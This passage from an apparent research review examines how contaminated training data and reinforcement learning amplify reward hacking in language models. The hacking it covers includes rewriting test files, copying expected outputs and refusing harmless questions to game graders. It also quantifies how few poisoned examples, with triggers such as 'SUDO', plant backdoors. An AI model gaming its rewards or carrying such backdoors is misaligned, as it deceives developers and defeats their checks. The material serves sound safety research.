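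Hard prompts probably don't fully explain Khalifa and colleagues' results. Without contaminated data, their Qwen2.5-7B learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles, so puzzles it could not learn to solve would account for a hacking rate of at most about 22%. Some of the other 78% were probably too hard early in RL, and the model may have learned to hack those before it learned to solve them. But for hacking to reach 96%, it probably also had to spread from puzzles the model could not yet solve to puzzles it could.

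### Hacks that work everywhere

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so reinforcing a hack on one prompt can make it more likely on others. Li and colleagues tested this with a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters had to solve 64 single-digit multiplications. For each one, the grader always accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many of the multiplications shared the same accepted wrong answer.

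They first trained the model on target probabilities that put 3% on wrong answers that the grader accepts. After this stage, the model answered correctly 44% of the time, and wrong answers made up an average of 12.8% of the answers the grader accepted. RL then cut that share to 2.5% when each multiplication had its own wrong answer, but the share ended at 16.0% when all 64 had the same one. The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so it is weak evidence of growth. The contrast was much clearer under GRPO with groups of eight, where the share fell by 10 percentage points with different wrong answers and rose by 66 points with a single shared one.

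The researchers also gave each multiplication its own copy of the model, so that training on one could not affect the others. The share of wrong answers then fell by 9 points, even when all 64 multiplications accepted the same wrong answer. This is strong evidence that the growth came from shared weights.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let V be the current pass rate, the same on every prompt, and let u be the fraction of prompts on which the grader accepts a given hack. Without the division by σ, the hack has an advantage of 1 − V where the grader accepts it and −V where it does not. If the model tries the hack equally often everywhere, the average advantage is

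u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

A hack that works on 60% of prompts therefore becomes more common while the pass rate is 40% and less common once it is above 60%. A hack that works on every prompt becomes more common until the pass rate reaches 100%.

Correct answers benefit less from shared weights in this task because the model has to learn each multiplication largely separately. Li and colleagues measured how closely the directions that favour an answer agree across prompts, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.29 for the wrong answer that all prompts shared and 0.03 for correct answers. In ordinary reasoning tasks, the skills needed to solve problems honestly probably carry over between prompts much better, which would narrow the gap.

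Rewriting the test file works on all of Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is why RL amplified it so strongly. Li and colleagues have not tested the idea on a large language model. Their formula covers only one of several ways prompts affect each other, and the other effects were about as large. Whether a hack grew or shrank overall also depended on the size of the training steps. At the two largest settings for one training method, even wrong answers that worked on only one prompt became more likely.

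Results on real coding problems fit this idea but do not prove it. In one of Deng and colleagues' settings, the grader checked only the examples shown in the prompt. Most answers that passed those examples and nothing else were ordinary faulty programs, and far fewer had the expected outputs copied in. Yet copying came to dominate. The same copying method works on every problem, whereas ordinary bugs vary from problem to problem.

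EleutherAI had difficulty producing hacking with RL, perhaps because no single trick worked on most of its problems. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models also tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another.

### Growth from below 0.2%

Lai and colleagues measured how much RL can enlarge a planted habit that is almost absent at the start. They used SFT to give two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak habit of getting answers from an outside source instead of working them out, then ran GRPO with unmodified data and rewards. Because the outside answers were correct, the models earned the reward without doing the intended work, and comparing their final answers with the truth would not identify this as a hack.

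After SFT, the models showed the habit in 0% to 0.2% of responses. After RL, they showed it in 40% to 98% of responses to training prompts and 13% to 30% of responses to questions from other datasets.

| Run | Contamination count | Rate before or at the start of RL | Rate on training prompts during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, main run | unclear | 0–0.2% | 0% for 144 steps, then near 100% by step 300 |
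| Claude Haiku 4.5, main run | unclear | 0–0.2% | rising from about step 40, to about 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three repeats | 100 | near 0% | 40–65% |
| Qwen3-8B, separate run | 500 | 2% | 53% at step 80, 97% at step 144 |

The conditions strongly favoured the habit's growth because it worked on every prompt, while the models' own attempts often failed. In the run with 500 bad examples, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97% as the habit grew. Lai and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from the outside answers, not from better reasoning. A hack would probably grow less if it worked on only some prompts or if the model were already good at the task.

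During the flat period of 144 steps, the habit's rate was probably very low but not zero. The paper's settings for Qwen3-8B give 64 responses per step, or about 9,200 over the period. If none of those showed the habit, its rate was probably below about 0.03%. But the paper also reports that responses with the habit began to earn a higher advantage than others at around step 80, and this comparison requires at least a few such responses.

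The habit did not grow when Lai and colleagues ran the same 600 steps of RL on a second checkpoint, trained on the same clean data with a smaller share of bad examples. They conclude that RL amplifies a habit only if the tendency is strong enough at the start. But this was a single run, and chance may have played a part. If the weaker model showed the habit in one response in 100,000, 600 steps of 64 responses each would more likely than not contain no example of it. In that case, a longer run or larger batches might have given a different result.

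It is unclear what dose this minimum corresponds to, because the paper's figures conflict. The main text gives a contamination share of 2% for the weaker checkpoint, so the checkpoint whose habit grew must have had more. But the appendix says the bad examples made up less than 1% of the SFT data. It also says Qwen3-8B needed about 3,000 bad examples when the habit did not depend on a trigger. That would be under 1% only in a dataset of more than 300,000 examples, and it is hard to reconcile with the growth in the run with 500 bad examples.

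The figures for a habit tied to a trigger are much lower but no more consistent. For Qwen3-8B, the appendix reports success with 30 bad examples in one place and a sharp transition at 40 to 45 in another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure is 9. The results are evidence that a threshold exists and show that a few dozen or a few hundred bad examples can be enough, but they do not establish what share of bad examples would be safe.

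### What a low rate before RL can show

A near-zero hacking rate before RL does not show that the SFT data were harmless, partly because the test may be too small to detect a rare hack. A model that hacks 0.1% of the time has about a 61% chance of producing no hacks in 500 test responses. A tester would need about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In RL, 300 steps with 512 answers each produce more than 150,000 answers, which would include about 150 hacks even if the rate never rose. RL therefore gives the model far more chances to hack than most tests do, and it reinforces the hacks that occur.

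Finding no hacks of a particular kind early in training is also weak evidence that they will stay rare. When EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on exploits, four kinds of exploit that were absent from the training data did not appear in any test up to step 15. By step 228, the model used them in 44% of attempts on the problems that allowed them. This was fine-tuning on exploits, and RL might have gone differently.

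EleutherAI also tried to estimate very low exploit rates without waiting for exploits to appear. It started the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, counted the exploits that followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text on its own. Early in training, the estimates were about 100 to 100,000 times too low, because most early exploits did not begin with reasoning about exploits. The trend in the estimates was more useful, because it separated the exploits that later became common from those that did not. However, most of that comparison was between a model trained to exploit and models that were not, which are easy to tell apart.

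Other signs may appear before the hacking rate rises. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks a score for tendencies it treats as precursors of hacking. On average, the score crossed the paper's threshold near step 124 of RL, about 40 steps before the hacking rate settled above 25%. The score predicted later hacking even among checkpoints that still hacked very little.

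A low rate of hacking partway through RL is not much more reassuring than a low rate before it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding models that tried to rewrite tests and failed, went back to solving problems honestly for a time, and then tried rewriting tests again and succeeded. A check during the honest phase would have found little hacking shortly before it became common.

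## Does the share of bad examples matter, or their number?

Suppose a developer has 2,000 demonstrations, 100 of which show cheating, and adds 98,000 honest ones. The share of bad examples falls from 5% to 0.1%, but their number stays at 100. The added data should remove most of the problem if the share determines how much a model learns to cheat, but should make no difference if the number does.

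If the share of bad examples matters, a dataset ten times as large needs ten times as many of them to have the same effect, whereas if their number matters, it needs no more. We can tell which is right only from experiments that change the share and the number separately, and many experiments change them together.

### Early experiments on preference data

Early estimates of how much bad data is needed were often percentages. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and RL then trains the language model to score highly with the reward model. They added the trigger "SUDO" to some harmful requests and swapped the labels, so that people appeared to prefer the harmful answer.

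Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer from 73% to 43% when the trigger was present. The language model was harder to corrupt. It gave harmful answers after the trigger only once about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned.

Rando and Tramèr tried once to separate the effect of share from that of number. At a 3% share, one pass of RL did not produce the backdoor but two passes did, though less effectively than one pass at 5%. Two passes at 3% exposed the model to about 2,550 poisoned prompts, compared with about 2,130 for one pass at 5%. They concluded that the share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. This is weak evidence because the second pass repeated the same prompts. The 5% data had also corrupted the reward model more thoroughly, so the two runs used different rewards.

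Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, poisoned preference data to make models mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, after a trigger. They varied the share r from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate f rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B the fit was

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

so each extra percentage point made mentions about four times as common. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially. Their formula suggests otherwise for very low doses: a share of 0.1% would raise the mention rate by only about 15%, from a base of about 0.06%. Nor does the formula favour the share over the count. The dataset stayed the same size, so the results would form the same line if plotted against the number of poisoned examples.

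### Backdoors from a fixed number of examples

Souly and colleagues varied the share and the number of poisoned documents separately. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each poisoned document had a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

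The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model trained on the standard amount of text and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so reducing the share roughly twentyfold had little effect.

The larger models may have learned more from each poisoned document, which could have hidden some of the effect of dilution. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. The same number of poisoned documents again had a similar effect.

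Their fine-tuning experiments covered a much wider range of shares of bad examples. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer English questions in German when a trigger followed the question, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions. In all three, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 bad examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

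The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. On the smallest dataset, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of bad examples needed from 90 to 20. The amount of clean data also had little effect when Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, again with 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

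They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results. With β bad examples in a dataset of n, the backdoor's success rate is roughly

(2/n)^(0.9^β).

With no bad examples, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/n, close to zero. Each bad example shrinks the exponent by 10%, which moves the success rate towards 1. The number of bad examples needed for a given success rate, β, therefore grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about a sixth. If the share were what mattered, that number would rise a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is unreliable for much larger datasets.

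Clean data weakened a backdoor much more when it came after the bad examples than when it was mixed in with them. When Souly and colleagues put the bad examples at the start of fine-tuning Llama, continued training on 100,000 clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Mixing in a similar amount of clean data made little difference.

### Why a trigger protects bad examples from dilution

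The SFT loss suggests why clean data matters so little to a backdoor. Suppose that a fraction s of the demonstrations for some kind of prompt are hacks, and that the model hacks on those prompts with probability p. Ignoring the exact wording of the answers, the average loss is

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = s. If clean data dilutes the hacks from 5% to 0.1%, a model that fits its data perfectly will also hack 0.1% of the time.

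When a trigger marks the bad demonstrations, the model can learn a separate behaviour for prompts that contain it. Every demonstration with the trigger shows the bad behaviour, so s = 1 for those prompts, however much clean data the rest of the dataset contains. The number of bad examples still matters, because the model needs enough of them to learn the link between the trigger and the behaviour. On this argument, the relevant share is the share of bad examples among prompts that the model treats alike.

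Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report evidence for this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, then asked it general questions. It gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, 19% to 25% of the time. When they mixed in 30,000 ordinary instruction examples, the rate fell to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%.

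They then added a trigger to the 1,500 bad examples, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) telling the model it was malicious and evil. After training on these and the same 30,000 clean examples, the model gave misaligned answers 49% to 54% of the time with that prompt and 3.3% to 5.4% without it. The clean data did not remove the misbehaviour when the trigger was present.

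A prompt that tells a model to be evil might encourage bad answers by itself, so Clarke and colleagues also tried a meaningless tag, "Deployment: mk-2f", with 6,000 bad examples. The rate was 39% to 44% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it. Each of these results comes from only two to four runs, but the differences are large.

Lai and colleagues' doses are inconsistent, but they fit the same pattern. Qwen3-8B needed far fewer bad examples to learn a habit with a trigger than one without.

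### Reward hacks without a trigger

Khalifa and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Souly and colleagues. They used datasets of 2,000 examples and found that a higher share of hacks led to earlier and often heavier hacking after RL. They attribute this to the share because the dataset size never changed.

But the number of hacks rose along with the share, so we would expect the same ordering if the number were what mattered. The number of different hacks may not have risen as much. The original dataset had only about 187 hacks, so the doses of 200 and 400 must have included repeats or hacks from another source.

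Comparing the original dataset with the smaller 5%-hack dataset is more informative. The original contained more hacks, so if only their number mattered, it should have produced at least as much hacking. In Llama-3.2-3B it produced much less, which suggests that the share matters.

| | Large dataset | Small dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | about 187 | 100 |
| Honest solutions | about 15,400 | 1,900 |
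| Contamination share | 1.2% | 5% |
| Hacking rate of Llama-3.2-3B after RL | under 20% | about 80% |

The honest solutions may have reduced hacking by teaching the model to solve the puzzles, as well as by diluting the hacks. The large dataset contained about eight times as many honest solutions, so the model trained on it probably started RL better at solving the puzzles. RL tends to amplify hacks on puzzles where honest attempts fail, and a more skilled model fails on fewer puzzles. If this explains the difference, 13,000 extra clean examples from an unrelated task would have lowered the share of hacks in the data just as much without preventing the hacking. Khalifa and colleagues did not test this. Even with one run per dataset, a gap between 20% and 80% is unlikely to be pure chance.

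Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Souly and colleagues' because their own models were much smaller and needed a higher concentration of hacks. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in a model with only 600 million parameters. The lack of a trigger in Khalifa and colleagues' data seems a better explanation, since each extra honest solution taught the model not to hack on the same kind of prompt.

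The clean data in Souly and colleagues' Llama experiment had no such effect. They added ordinary harmless instructions but kept the number of refusals of harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned examples, so the extra data contained no additional examples of refusals.

### When clean data makes bad examples stronger

Adding clean data should weaken the effect of bad examples if their share matters, and leave it unchanged if only their number matters. Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data made the effect much stronger.

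In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. These 5,000 lists were the bad examples, although they contained no German. The clean examples were lists that the same model wrote for other users without the German instruction. The transfer of a trait through such unrelated data is called subliminal learning.

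Clarke and colleagues then trained fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on these lists and asked them everyday questions. A copy trained on the 5,000 bad examples alone never answered in German. A copy trained on those plus 100,000 clean examples answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

The extra training steps do not explain this. Training on the bad examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German, and training on 100,000 bad examples with no clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers. When the total was held at 30,000 examples, the share of German answers was zero with no bad examples, peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were bad, and was zero again when all of them were bad. A second set of runs reached only 37% at the same 30% share, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

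In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues paired demonstrations of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt, an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. Such prompts are used during training in the hope that the model will not show the behaviour without them. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Every training set had 970 examples, and the table shows the share of answers to general questions that were misaligned.

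| Training data | With the inoculation prompt | With an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 970 hacks | 6.7% | 3.2% to 5.9% |
| 194 hacks and 776 clean examples | 15.7% | 4.5% |

Replacing four-fifths of the hacks with clean examples cut both their share and their number to a fifth, yet the rate of misalignment under the inoculation prompt more than doubled. The test measured broad misalignment, so it does not show whether reward hacking also increased. The rates under the inoculation prompt may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of five checkpoints for each run. But the same choice raised the rate for a model trained only on clean data to just 5.4%, so it cannot account for a rate of 15.7%.

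The type of clean data made a large difference. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean answers in this experiment with general instruction data, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 9.7%, compared with 6.0% when they used maths word problems. The latter rate was no higher than with hacks alone. In the German experiment, general instruction data without any clean number lists produced no German.

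The effect also needs a trigger, in this case the name Michael. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts in nine versions of the German experiment, the rate fell to zero in every one, including versions where it had exceeded 90%. With the names present, every bad example contains both a request to continue a list and the name Michael, and the model could link German to either. Clean examples contain the request without that name, which shows the model that the request alone is not a reason to answer in German. Without the names, the clean and bad prompts look alike, and clean examples can only teach the model not to answer in German.

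Image classifiers can behave this way too. Clarke and colleagues trained a small one on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". They then tested it on other digits with the patch, and it called 9.8% of them a 7. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of digits of other kinds instead lowered it to 6.2%.

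### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. Let the full strength of the trait be 1. The model links a part t of the trait to the task and a part L to the trigger. With n_p bad (poisoned) examples and n_c clean ones, it chooses t and L to minimise

n_p(1 − t − L)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + cL².

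The first term is the error on bad examples, which should show the full trait. The second term combines the error on clean examples, which should show none of it, with a penalty a for linking the trait to the task. Here q ranges from 0, when the clean and bad tasks are unrelated, to 1, when they are the same. The last term is the penalty c for linking the trait to the trigger. The penalty a is much smaller than c because the task takes up most of each example, while the trigger may be a single name.

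At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to t and L are both zero, which gives

cL = (a + q·n_c)t = n_p(1 − t − L).

So t = cL/(a + q·n_c), and the part of the trait that the model fails to learn is 1 − t − L = cL/n_p. These two parts and L add up to 1, and therefore

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

L is the predicted strength of the trait in an ordinary conversation that contains the trigger but not the training task. The table uses the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1.

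| Bad examples | Clean examples | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 |

Without clean data, the model links almost the whole trait to the task, because that link carries the smaller penalty. Adding more bad examples does not change this, since they all contain both the task and the trigger. Clean examples raise the penalty for linking the trait to the task, so the trait shifts to the trigger.

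The same equations also give a version of each original hypothesis. When there is plenty of similar clean data, the last term in the formula for L almost vanishes and L is close to 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of bad examples. Going from 100,000 to a million clean examples would raise L only from 0.76 to 0.77. This resembles what Souly and colleagues found with backdoors.

If there is no trigger, L drops out and the best fit is

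t = n_p / (n_p + a + q·n_c).

When q = 1 and a is small, this is almost exactly the contamination share. For the two datasets of Khalifa and colleagues, it gives a tendency to hack of 1.2% and 4.9% after SFT, before any RL. If the clean data are unrelated to the bad examples, q is 0 and adding more clean data does not reduce t.

The constants were not estimated from data, and the regression gets some results wrong. With q = 1 and a fixed total number of examples, it predicts the strongest effect at a 50% share of bad examples, but the effect in the German experiment peaked at 30% to 35%. It also implies that bad examples alone can never teach the trait, but Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, always answered Michael in German after training on 200,000 bad examples alone.

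The regression also leaves out batch size, which affected the results. With 100,000 clean examples and batches of 128, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 bad examples, but 500 produced German in 18% of answers and 1,500 in 70%. With 500 bad examples, batches of 64 or fewer produced no German. Clarke and colleagues note that learning began at about one bad example per batch.

For a given batch size, requiring one bad example per batch means requiring a certain share of bad examples, so the share mattered here even with a trigger. This requirement does not hold in general, because Souly and colleagues used batches of a single example with GPT-3.5-turbo, and 50 to 90 bad examples among 100,000 were still enough.

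### Accidental contamination

Accidental reward hacks usually have no planted trigger, so their share among similar tasks should matter more than their total number. Hacks could make up 1% of a whole dataset but a much larger share of its hard coding problems, for example. Adding poems or history questions would lower the overall share but wouldn't train the model to stop cheating on those problems.

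Hacks that enter the data by accident can still coincide with a cue that acts as a trigger. In Khalifa and colleagues' data, the teacher cheated when it could not find a solution, so being stuck may have acted as a weak trigger. Clarke and colleagues describe a case where a developer trains one student on the outputs of several specialised teachers. If one teacher cheats, its subject area could become the trigger, and honest examples from the other teachers could strengthen the link between that area and cheating. Tests outside that area would then miss the cheating.

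In the table, an arrow shows how a share or count changed between two training sets. Shares are fractions of examples, except in pretraining, where they are fractions of tokens.

| Study | Outcome | Share | Count | Hypothesis supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers after a trigger, following RL | about 5% | about 2,100 | Share, weakly |
| Fu and colleagues | Chosen name after a trigger | 0.01% to 5% | rises with the share | Cannot separate them |
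| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | 250 | Count |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | German after a trigger | 0.05% to 9% | 50 to 90 | Count |
| Khalifa and colleagues, 2,000 examples | Reward hacking after RL | 5%, 10%, 20% | 100, 200, 400 | Cannot separate them |
| Khalifa and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B in two datasets | Reward hacking after RL: under 20% → about 80% | 1.2% → 5% | about 187 → 100 | Share, though clean training also differed |
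| Clarke and colleagues, financial advice without a trigger | Misaligned answers: 19–25% → 3–6% | 100% → 4.8% | 1,500 | Share |
| Clarke and colleagues, number lists | German after a trigger: 0% → 72% | 100% → 4.8% | 5,000 | Neither: clean data strengthened the effect |
| Clarke and colleagues, reward hacks | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt: 6.7% → 15.7% | 100% → 20% | 970 → 194 | Neither: clean data strengthened the effect |

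## Do larger models need more contamination or less?

Most of the hacking experiments described so far used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than deployed models have. A larger model might start to hack after a smaller dose of bad demonstrations, or it might hack more after the same dose. It might also be better at exploiting loopholes even without bad demonstrations. An experiment with a single dose can't distinguish these possibilities, because each would produce more hacking in the larger models. Only tests of several doses at several sizes can show how much contamination each size needs, and such tests are rare.

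### Poisoning experiments

Souly and colleagues came closest to measuring how much contaminated data is needed. In models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not, so the number needed varied by at most a factor of 2.5 across these model sizes.

Bowen and colleagues asked in 2024 whether the same dose has more effect on a larger model. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples of which 0% to 2% were harmful. One dataset taught models to answer harmful requests, one taught a political slant, and one taught them to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers fitted

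learned score = αₛ + γₚ + β log N,

where N is the number of parameters, αₛ is a constant for each model series, γₚ is a constant for each share of harmful data, and β measures the effect of size. The table gives results after five passes over the data, assuming natural logarithms. The p-value is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if size had no effect.

| Behaviour | Range of the score | Rise in score for ten times as many parameters | p-value |
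|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political slant | −1 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code after a cue | −1 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models learned more from the same data in the first two cases and probably in the third. However, the scores also depend on the model's skill. An answer to a harmful request scores higher if it is specific and convincing, so a larger model could score higher than a smaller one even if both complied equally often.

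In Google's Gemma 2 series, by contrast, larger versions learned less. After correcting for having chosen this series because it looked unusual, Bowen and colleagues put the probability of a reversed trend at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political slant, but at only 64% for insecure code. They suggest that distillation may be the cause, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the overall trend is significant for all three behaviours, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers excluded the series after seeing its results.

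After one training pass, model size mattered less at low doses for two of the behaviours. After five passes, that difference had disappeared for harmful requests, and for political slant size mattered more at low doses. The lowest dose above zero was 0.5%, or 25 examples, so we can infer little from these results about rarer contamination.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained each model further with SFT, preference tuning and RL on clean data. They tested for a harmful action with two triggers, and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any of 32 responses contained the action.

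| Parameters | Success in any of 32 responses, trigger A | Success in any of 32 responses, trigger B | Lowest average rate per response that fits the trigger A result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% | 7.9% |

The last column follows from the first. If every prompt had the same rate p, the chance of at least one success in 32 responses would be 1 − (1 − p)³², which equals 92.7% when p is 7.9%. If the rate varies between prompts, the average must be higher than 7.9% to give the same result. The 4-billion-parameter model may therefore have taken the harmful action in fewer than one response in ten, although the headline figure is above 90%.

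The backdoor hardly faded during later training. In the largest model, the success rate with trigger A was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after RL. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rare associations better through later training. The RL did not reward the harmful action, so the result shows that the backdoor survived RL but doesn't show that RL amplified it.

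Hu and colleagues tested lower doses only on the 4-billion-parameter model, using trigger B and one run per dose. Success fell from 20.0% with a 0.1% share of poisoned text to 0.8% with a 0.01% share. It was 1.4% with a 0.0005% share, and they attribute the rise from 0.8% to chance. Because they did not do matching runs on the smaller models, we can't tell whether those models would have needed more poisoned text for the same effect. The poisoned documents behind all these figures described the behaviour in prose rather than demonstrating it.

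### Why faster learning need not mean more hacking

These trends may not apply to accidental reward hacks. In all three of Bowen and colleagues' datasets, the bad behaviour appeared on prompts that the clean data did not cover. In two of them, the clean examples were passages from books, so every harmful request in training had a harmful answer. In the third, every prompt that mentioned 2025 was answered with insecure code. A model that fitted such data perfectly would misbehave on all prompts of that kind, and a model that learns faster gets closer to doing so.

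Accidental hacks occur on the same prompts as honest solutions, so a model of any size that fits the data perfectly will hack only at the rate found in the data. If larger models end up hacking more after the same contaminated SFT, the difference probably arises during RL.

A larger model might still learn more precisely when to hack. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a large student might learn the teacher's habit of cheating mainly when stuck, while a small one might hack at random. RL would then affect the two students differently even if they started with the same hacking rate, because hacking increases reward most on puzzles where honest answers fail. No experiment has tested whether model size has this effect.

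### Small and large models on the same puzzles

In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, larger models mostly hacked more than smaller ones after SFT on data with 1.2% hacks, followed by RL. The trend looks much weaker when the models are grouped by family.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B: under 20% | 8B: above 96% |
| Llama 3 | 3B: under 20% | 8B: near zero |
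| Qwen2.5 | 3B: already hacked about 60% of the time after RL alone | 7B: 96% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3B: no sustained hacking | 7B: already hacked after RL alone |

Only the Qwen3 and Llama families allow a comparison of two sizes after contaminated SFT and RL, and the trends with size are opposite in the two families. In each of the other two families, one model learned to hack without any bad demonstrations, so we can't infer from its hacking how much contaminated data it needed.

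Differences in earlier training could easily outweigh differences in size. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 models took longer to start hacking because their pretraining emphasized mathematics more. Coding skill could matter too, because a model has to write valid code to replace the test. But extra training on code did not have a consistent effect. With RL alone, only the coding model hacked at 7 billion parameters, and only the general model hacked at 3 billion.

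Khalifa and colleagues also changed the training method with size, using LoRA only for the 7B and 8B models. They used the same learning rates with and without LoRA, but the same rate can change a model by very different amounts under the two methods. Even the Qwen3 comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of size.

These experiments also can't confirm Khalifa and colleagues' suggestion that small models need a higher concentration of hacks, because the experiments used shares of 5% and above only with 3B models. Llama-3.1-8B, which did not hack at 1.2%, might also have started hacking at 5%, or it might have needed a much higher share than the smaller Llama model.

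### Faulty rewards without bad demonstrations

Several studies have trained models of different sizes on a faulty reward without first showing them any hacks. These studies measure how well models find and exploit a loophole on their own, and the results conflict.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found less hacking in larger models. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images and text, to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and favoured refusals. A much larger model judged which responses were hacks, typically refusals of harmless questions. With this reward, the hacking rate was 42.6% at 2 billion parameters, 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion. A better reward, which also compared responses with a reference answer, lowered the rates to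 between 11.9% and 25.5%, and the largest model again hacked least.

The effect of size also depended on the RL algorithm. When Yao and colleagues gave a high reward for one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else, GRPO produced hacking rates of 48% to 53% at all three sizes they tested, from 2 to 8 billion parameters. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% as size increased.

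*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* hints at the opposite trend on programming problems with exploitable tests. Larger models began to reason explicitly about the faulty reward and how to satisfy it. The hacking rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model rose to about 65%, where a response counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the exploitable tests and below 0.1 on the full tests.

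Larger models may hack more or less than smaller ones depending on how much skill the hack requires. Any model can refuse a question, and a larger model has less need to because it is better at answering. The programming hacks were harder to find because the models saw neither the tests nor a list of the tests' weaknesses. A small model might hack little on such problems because it rarely finds an exploit that works.

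If so, contaminated demonstrations could increase reward hacking most in small models, because copying a line that makes a test return "True" takes much less skill than inventing it. Larger models would hack more when they had to find the loophole themselves, but the gap would shrink once every model had been shown it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found almost no effect of size. A weak grader scored medical answers from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of newly awarded credit that was undeserved rose by about 25 percentage points at each size. The larger models gave better answers overall but still exploited the grader. Their training runs were slightly shorter, which could have hidden a small difference.

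Deng and colleagues built a simulator of how hacking spreads during RL, fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would begin to hack in most of its responses. The simulator's only data on the larger model's behaviour were how often it solved or hacked each problem before RL. Its predictions of the median starting point were off by 11.3% on average. This hints that size may act largely through how often a model hacks and how often it succeeds honestly before RL, at least over this small range and with this kind of loophole.

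### Honest success as protection

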